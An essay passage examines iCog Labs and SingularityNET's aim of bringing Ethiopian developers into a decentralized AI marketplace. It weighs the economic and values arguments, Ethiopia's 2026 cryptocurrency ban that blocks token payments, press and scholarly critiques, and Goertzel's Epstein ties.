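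"Despite our reputation, we don't have our own product," Hruy told the newspaper. As an outsourcing company, iCog earned money only while clients paid for its programmers' time, and it had no product sales to rely on when they left. Industry experts warned in the same article that AI might be able to write code on its own within five years. That forecast looks too slow, since AI already writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

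Hruy said iCog's next move would be a product, and the company is turning towards Ethiopian customers. Domestic demand is weak, but smaller firms have begun to find customers. Hassab AI, which turns speech in Amharic and other Ethiopian languages into text, had five major clients by May 2025 and had grown from two staff to ten. Addis AI, which offers an Amharic-language assistant, had reached 95,000 users about a year after it started, without outside investment.

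## The aim of including developers from poor countries, and how it was received

SingularityNET's backers gave two reasons for bringing in programmers from countries such as Ethiopia. Hruy Tsegaye of iCog argued that an open marketplace would narrow the gap between rich and poor. Goertzel argued that AGI would have better values if it learned from people in the developing world. Either argument could be right without the other, since the marketplace might enrich Ethiopian programmers without affecting the values of AI, and an AI might learn from Ethiopians who are paid nothing.

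### The economic argument

Hruy Tsegaye wrote *How Decentralized AI Can Change the Lives of Millions* in about late 2017, while working for SingularityNET. He began with how technology companies concentrate wealth. WhatsApp had around 50 employees when Facebook bought it for $19 billion, and Instagram had 13 when it sold for $1 billion. He also expected automation to remove low-paid jobs first, including the farming, factory and driving work that many Africans depend on. Africans would then lose income to machines whose profits went to a few people elsewhere.

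His remedy was a marketplace where Africans would both sell and buy AI tools. A developer could list a tool and earn money whenever somebody used it. A small company or a poor government could rent tools it could not afford to build, for instance to find patterns in its rainfall records. Because the community would own and govern the platform, no intermediary would take a share of each sale.

To show how badly African buyers fared, Hruy cited a city administration in eastern Ethiopia that had paid $42,735 for a website built with Joomla, which is free. The city overpaid for setting up the site, presumably because nobody there knew the going rate. Published prices might have helped, though the city would still have needed someone who could tell a good service from a bad one.

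Goertzel later illustrated the aim with the example of a "12-year-old genius from Tajikistan". On an open network, such a child could offer a program without a degree, an employer or a visa, but would still need customers and a way to spend the earnings.

### Whether an open listing brings buyers

In *Marketplace for AI Models*, Kumar, Finley and colleagues (2020) considered network effects crucial to an AI marketplace's success, because buyers attract sellers, whose products attract more buyers. Their web search found 24 companies or projects building such marketplaces. None of those already open listed more than 24 AI models, so they concluded that none had been widely adopted, although the number of models listed is a poor measure of sales. SingularityNET was still in beta, and the review gives no usage figures for it.

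The review is more useful in explaining why newcomers struggle. Buyers can't easily judge an AI program before they pay for it, so they rely on the seller's reputation, which a newcomer lacks. Pricing is also difficult, because a lone developer may have no comparable product to go by. Kumar and colleagues suggested independent tests of each model and auctions to set prices. They favoured decentralized marketplaces, so they had no obvious motive to exaggerate the difficulties.

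They also explained that the company in the middle earns a fee on each sale, which gives it a reason to check who the sellers are, match them with buyers and settle disputes. A decentralized marketplace can provide the same services, but somebody has to organize and pay for them. Hruy counted the fee as pure loss to the seller. That may be true for an established firm, but an unknown programmer in Addis Ababa probably needs those services more than anyone.

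### Turning tokens into money in Ethiopia

If an Ethiopian developer does find buyers, the buyers pay in FET, the token that replaced SingularityNET's own. Under the rules in force in late 2026, the developer can't lawfully exchange FET for birr, Ethiopia's currency, without express authorization from the central bank.

The obstacle predates the present ban. In June 2022 the National Bank of Ethiopia said that it did not recognize virtual currency for trading or payment, according to Addis News (2022). On 27 February 2026 the bank's *Notice on Illegal Birr-Paired Peer-to-Peer (P2P) Transactions via Trading Platforms* (2026) prohibited people from trading cryptocurrency with one another for birr. A much wider notice, issued on 23 July, covers the use, purchase, sale, exchange and transfer of virtual assets, according to an Ethiopian law firm in LEX Africa's *Ethiopia's Virtual Asset Ban Explained*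 (2026). Capital Ethiopia (2026) reported that the central bank said it wanted to close loopholes.

The table applies these rules to a developer in Ethiopia who has no special authorization.

| What the developer does | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Collects FET for calls to an AI service | Apparently prohibited, as a transfer of a virtual asset |
| Keeps FET in a digital wallet | Unclear |
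| Swaps FET for another cryptocurrency | Prohibited |
| Sells FET for birr | Prohibited |
| Exports a service and receives dollars through a bank | Allowed, and the developer may keep all the dollars |

Lawyers and journalists disagree about whether the ban covers holding tokens. LEX Africa finds no separate rule against merely holding them, while Launch Base Africa's *From Binance Unblocks to Total Ban* (2026) argues that the ban on safekeeping gives the authorities grounds to act against anyone who has a crypto wallet. The law firm's reading is closer to the notice, but it is of little help to developers because they still can't spend the tokens they hold.

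Payment in dollars became more attractive in the same month the central bank acted against trading tokens for birr. Since 11 February 2026, the National Bank of Ethiopia's *Notice on Relaxation of Foreign Exchange Directives (FXD/01/2024)* (2026) has allowed any exporter of services to keep all its foreign earnings in a foreign-currency account indefinitely. A programmer who invoices a foreign client in the ordinary way is therefore in a much stronger legal position than one who sells the same work on the marketplace. This may not have hurt iCog if its clients pay it in dollars.

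Selling the tokens abroad doesn't solve the problem either. LEX Africa warns that transactions on foreign platforms can still fall under Ethiopian law, and that foreign exchange still has to pass through banks or authorized dealers. iCog advertises a location in Dubai, and a company there could perhaps accept tokens and pay the Addis Ababa office through a bank. But LEX Africa advises businesses to include foreign affiliates when they check their exposure, and a programmer working alone wouldn't have a foreign office to use this way.

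Hruy's plan also relied on African customers, but Ethiopian firms can't lawfully buy FET either. The February notice on foreign exchange lets banks issue holders of foreign-currency accounts international cards for online purchases, subject to conditions. So an Ethiopian business with such an account may find it easier to pay for an AI subscription from a large American company than for a service on a network meant to end such companies' dominance.

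Some people will ignore the ban. In 2022 the central bank was concerned that Ethiopians were already using cryptocurrencies widely, and the July notice sets no penalties, so any punishment would have to come from existing laws. The rules may also loosen, since the bank says it is preparing a full set of regulations for digital assets. Launch Base Africa thinks the ban may be a placeholder until then, though it adds that placeholders tend to become permanent. A developer in another poor country might be able to cash out legally under that country's rules. But the payment system was supposed to work for anyone with an internet connection, and it currently fails in Ethiopia, the African country where SingularityNET had its closest ties.

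### Who would own the network

Hruy's claim about community ownership depends on who holds the tokens and who pays for the work. In principle, Ethiopian programmers could once have bought tokens and gained a say in decisions, but their wages left little to spend on them. Today they would also need the central bank's authorization.

Because SingularityNET's foundation pays for much of the work, it has considerable power over which projects go ahead, regardless of the voting rules. Like a supplier to a large customer, iCog may have influence because its programmers know the software, but it doesn't control the budget. The merger of SingularityNET's token into FET moved decisions about the currency even further from Addis Ababa, to an alliance with other blockchain projects.

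Hruy promised more than contract work. He wanted a system in which profits went to the majority instead of a few owners, and evidence that SingularityNET pays Ethiopian contractors wouldn't show that it had achieved this. Programmers can still benefit from a network without owning any of it, and regular contracts may be worth more to them than a vote.

### The argument from values

Goertzel made the second argument in *Artificial Intelligence for the Developing World*, published in iCog's magazine in August 2017. He reasoned that AI was so valuable to companies and governments that they were unlikely to stop developing it. An AI with arbitrary values would probably behave in ways that people disliked, so its makers should give it the better human values. An AGI that interacted with a wide range of people would absorb all kinds of values, including those of dictators and criminals as well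 as teachers and doctors, though not necessarily in equal measure.

He wrote that people in the developing world more often ask others for help with problems that people in rich countries would pay to solve. He considered this mutual aid one of the main virtues that AGI should have.

Goertzel cited no study to support that contrast and said only that many people had observed it. Even if he is right, the habit may owe something to poverty, since people who can't afford insurance or a plumber have to rely on their neighbours. He partly acknowledged this when he wrote that a modern economy sometimes diminishes "everyday humanity". On that view, if the marketplace brought the prosperity Hruy hoped for, it could erode the values Goertzel hoped it would preserve.

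The marketplace fits the argument awkwardly, because Goertzel contrasted mutual aid with "rigid, precisely-defined monetary exchanges" and SingularityNET's payment system consists of such exchanges, with a signed message for each call. If AGI did emerge from thousands of programs buying services from one another, as Goertzel hoped, it would have had much more practice at trade than at mutual aid.

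His worry that AI will give some people's values more weight than others' has better support. An essay published by the Global Center on AI Governance cites research in which large language models, given psychological tests, responded most like people from rich Western countries. These models learn mainly from text and from the feedback their makers give them, so Ethiopians can influence a model's values by choosing the text or giving the feedback, but probably not by making the program run faster.

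Goertzel listed the brainpower of young scientists and the spirit of mutual aid as separate contributions, and did not claim that a programmer's character affects the code. Most of iCog's known work is an example of the first contribution. Its pattern miner, for instance, would flag the same combination of a drug and a rash if someone in Boston had written it. OpenPsi is more closely related to values, because somebody has to decide which needs a robot has and how much each one counts. But the people who choose those needs may not be the people who write the program that compares them.

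YaNetu, an AI teacher for tablets that iCog was developing, is a better example of how local values might enter an AI system. Getnet told Undark that he wanted it to speak Amharic, adapt to each child and run on the same software as Sophia. The plan gave local people a large role in writing the curriculum. They would decide which stories the teacher told and what behaviour it praised, so Ethiopian values could reach the children directly. Those values would reach an AGI only if its developers trained it on the lessons or on children's conversations with the tablet, and there is no sign that this happened.

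### Press and technical reviewers

Press coverage of iCog in 2018 was favorable but said little about the marketplace. Undark sent reporters to the company's office and published a sympathetic profile that never mentions SingularityNET. It gave most space to Getnet's argument that Ethiopia should skip the manufacturing stage of development and invest in a high-tech workforce. J.P. Singh, then a professor at the University of Edinburgh, saw an opportunity for developing countries but warned that political institutions would have to catch up. Renata Avila of the World Wide Web Foundation wanted communities to help design the AI systems that served them and to benefit from their own data. Her view was close to SingularityNET's stated aim, but she was discussing local AI in general.

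The profile is good evidence of what iCog's staff were building and hoping for, but much weaker evidence that their hopes were realistic, because most of the predictions came from Getnet.

Worth's earlier article on iCog, which predates SingularityNET, deserves less trust. It closely matches *Artificial Intelligence Ignites in Ethiopia*, a draft in the released papers of Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender. Epstein's foundation had asked Goertzel in July 2014 for help with a feature on the laboratory. In *Goertzel vs Epstein*, Goertzel says that Epstein gave the laboratory $25,000 that year, largely because he wanted a press release about funding AI in Africa. It is unclear whether Worth's editors knew of the connection. The article's details about iCog's staff and clients may well be accurate, but they should not count as independent confirmation.

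Technical reviewers discussed the platform but not iCog. In *An Overview of Blockchain Integration with Robotics and Artificial Intelligence*, Lopes and Alexandre (2018) wrote that SingularityNET had "overwhelmed the media with monumental ideas and objectives", but predicted that such marketplaces would be crucial for robots. A robot could buy a skill when it needed one, so its makers would not have to program every skill in advance. Lopes and Alexandre considered the whole field to be in its infancy and did not test SingularityNET's software. They were hardly hostile to the technology, since the Tezos foundation, which backs another blockchain, partly funded their work. Neither they nor Kumar and colleagues examined whether developers in poor countries were earning anything.

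Journalists wrote about iCog and reviewers wrote about the SingularityNET platform, but hardly anyone outside the two organizations examined the connection between them, by which the claim about inclusion has to be judged.

### Ethiopian officials

The government's attitude toward advanced technology was mixed. Getnet complained to Undark in 2018 that the government saw it as a luxury and preferred to encourage manufacturing. But the Ministry of Science and Technology had helped to publish Goertzel's essay the year before, and Prime Minister Abiy received Sophia a few weeks after Getnet's complaint appeared. According to a 2017 World Wide Web Foundation report quoted by Undark, the security services were also using AI to break encryption and to find patterns in social media posts that could identify dissidents.

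By 2026 the government was promoting AI openly. In February the Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute opened a research and innovation centre with Addis Ababa University and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP, *Ethiopia Launches an AI UniPod*, 2026). *Ethiopia’s AI Moment* (2026), from the state news agency ENA, celebrated Abiy's appointment as the African Union's champion for AI and digital health. Officials now agreed with Getnet that Ethiopia needed AI, but over the same months the central bank was excluding cryptocurrency, which SingularityNET's marketplace uses for payment.

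### Scholars who question the goal

Some scholars object to the aim itself. The essay from the Global Center on AI Governance doesn't mention iCog or SingularityNET, but it challenges the idea that Africa's main problem is exclusion from advanced AI. It argues that Africans already work in the industry, mining its minerals and moderating and labelling its data, but that too many of them do the tedious, badly paid and sometimes harmful work. Bringing in more people would not change that unless they also moved into better positions.

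The essay also attacks AGI as a goal, arguing that researchers have modelled machine intelligence on a narrow Western idea of abstract reasoning, whereas many African societies also count wisdom and responsibility for others as intelligence. Goertzel's argument from values is similar, but he concluded that AGI should learn from those societies, while the essay concludes that Africans should be free to pursue other kinds of AI. Recent progress in AI has weakened the essay's claim that AGI exists mainly in the imagination, but its objection about Africans' place in the industry doesn't depend on that claim.

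Alan Blackwell, Addisu Damena and Tesfa Tegegne raised a related objection in a 2021 study of AI research in Ethiopia's Amhara region. They wrote in their abstract, reposted by Benzon (2021) in *Inventing Artificial Intelligence in Ethiopia*, that most AI research assumes Western culture, business and politics are enough to understand how the technology should develop. By that standard, it matters who decides what to work on as well as who writes the code. iCog's programmers did skilled work, not mining or labelling, but much of their research started from Goertzel's design for AGI.

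In his statement about Epstein, Goertzel wrote that he had tried to build AGI in a decentralized and participatory way, but conceded that he had "not been entirely able to escape the wealth and power dynamics" around him. He was explaining how he had raised money for research, but the remark applies equally well to iCog Labs, which depended on the contacts of its American co-founder.

He had also seen a financial advantage in Ethiopia's low wages. In *Hello from Jeffrey Epstein's Foundation*, an email exchange about the proposed feature, Goertzel (2014) estimated that a human-level thinking machine might take hundreds more person-years of programming. He wrote that developing it somewhere like Ethiopia would make the cost much easier to cover from private funds or consulting income. At the wages he had reported in 2012, a hundred programmers would cost between $120,000 and $240,000 a year.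 He had other motives too, and in the same notes he praised open-source projects for spreading knowledge and influence more widely. But Hruy's argument succeeds only if Ethiopian wages rise, which would reduce the financial advantage Goertzel saw there.
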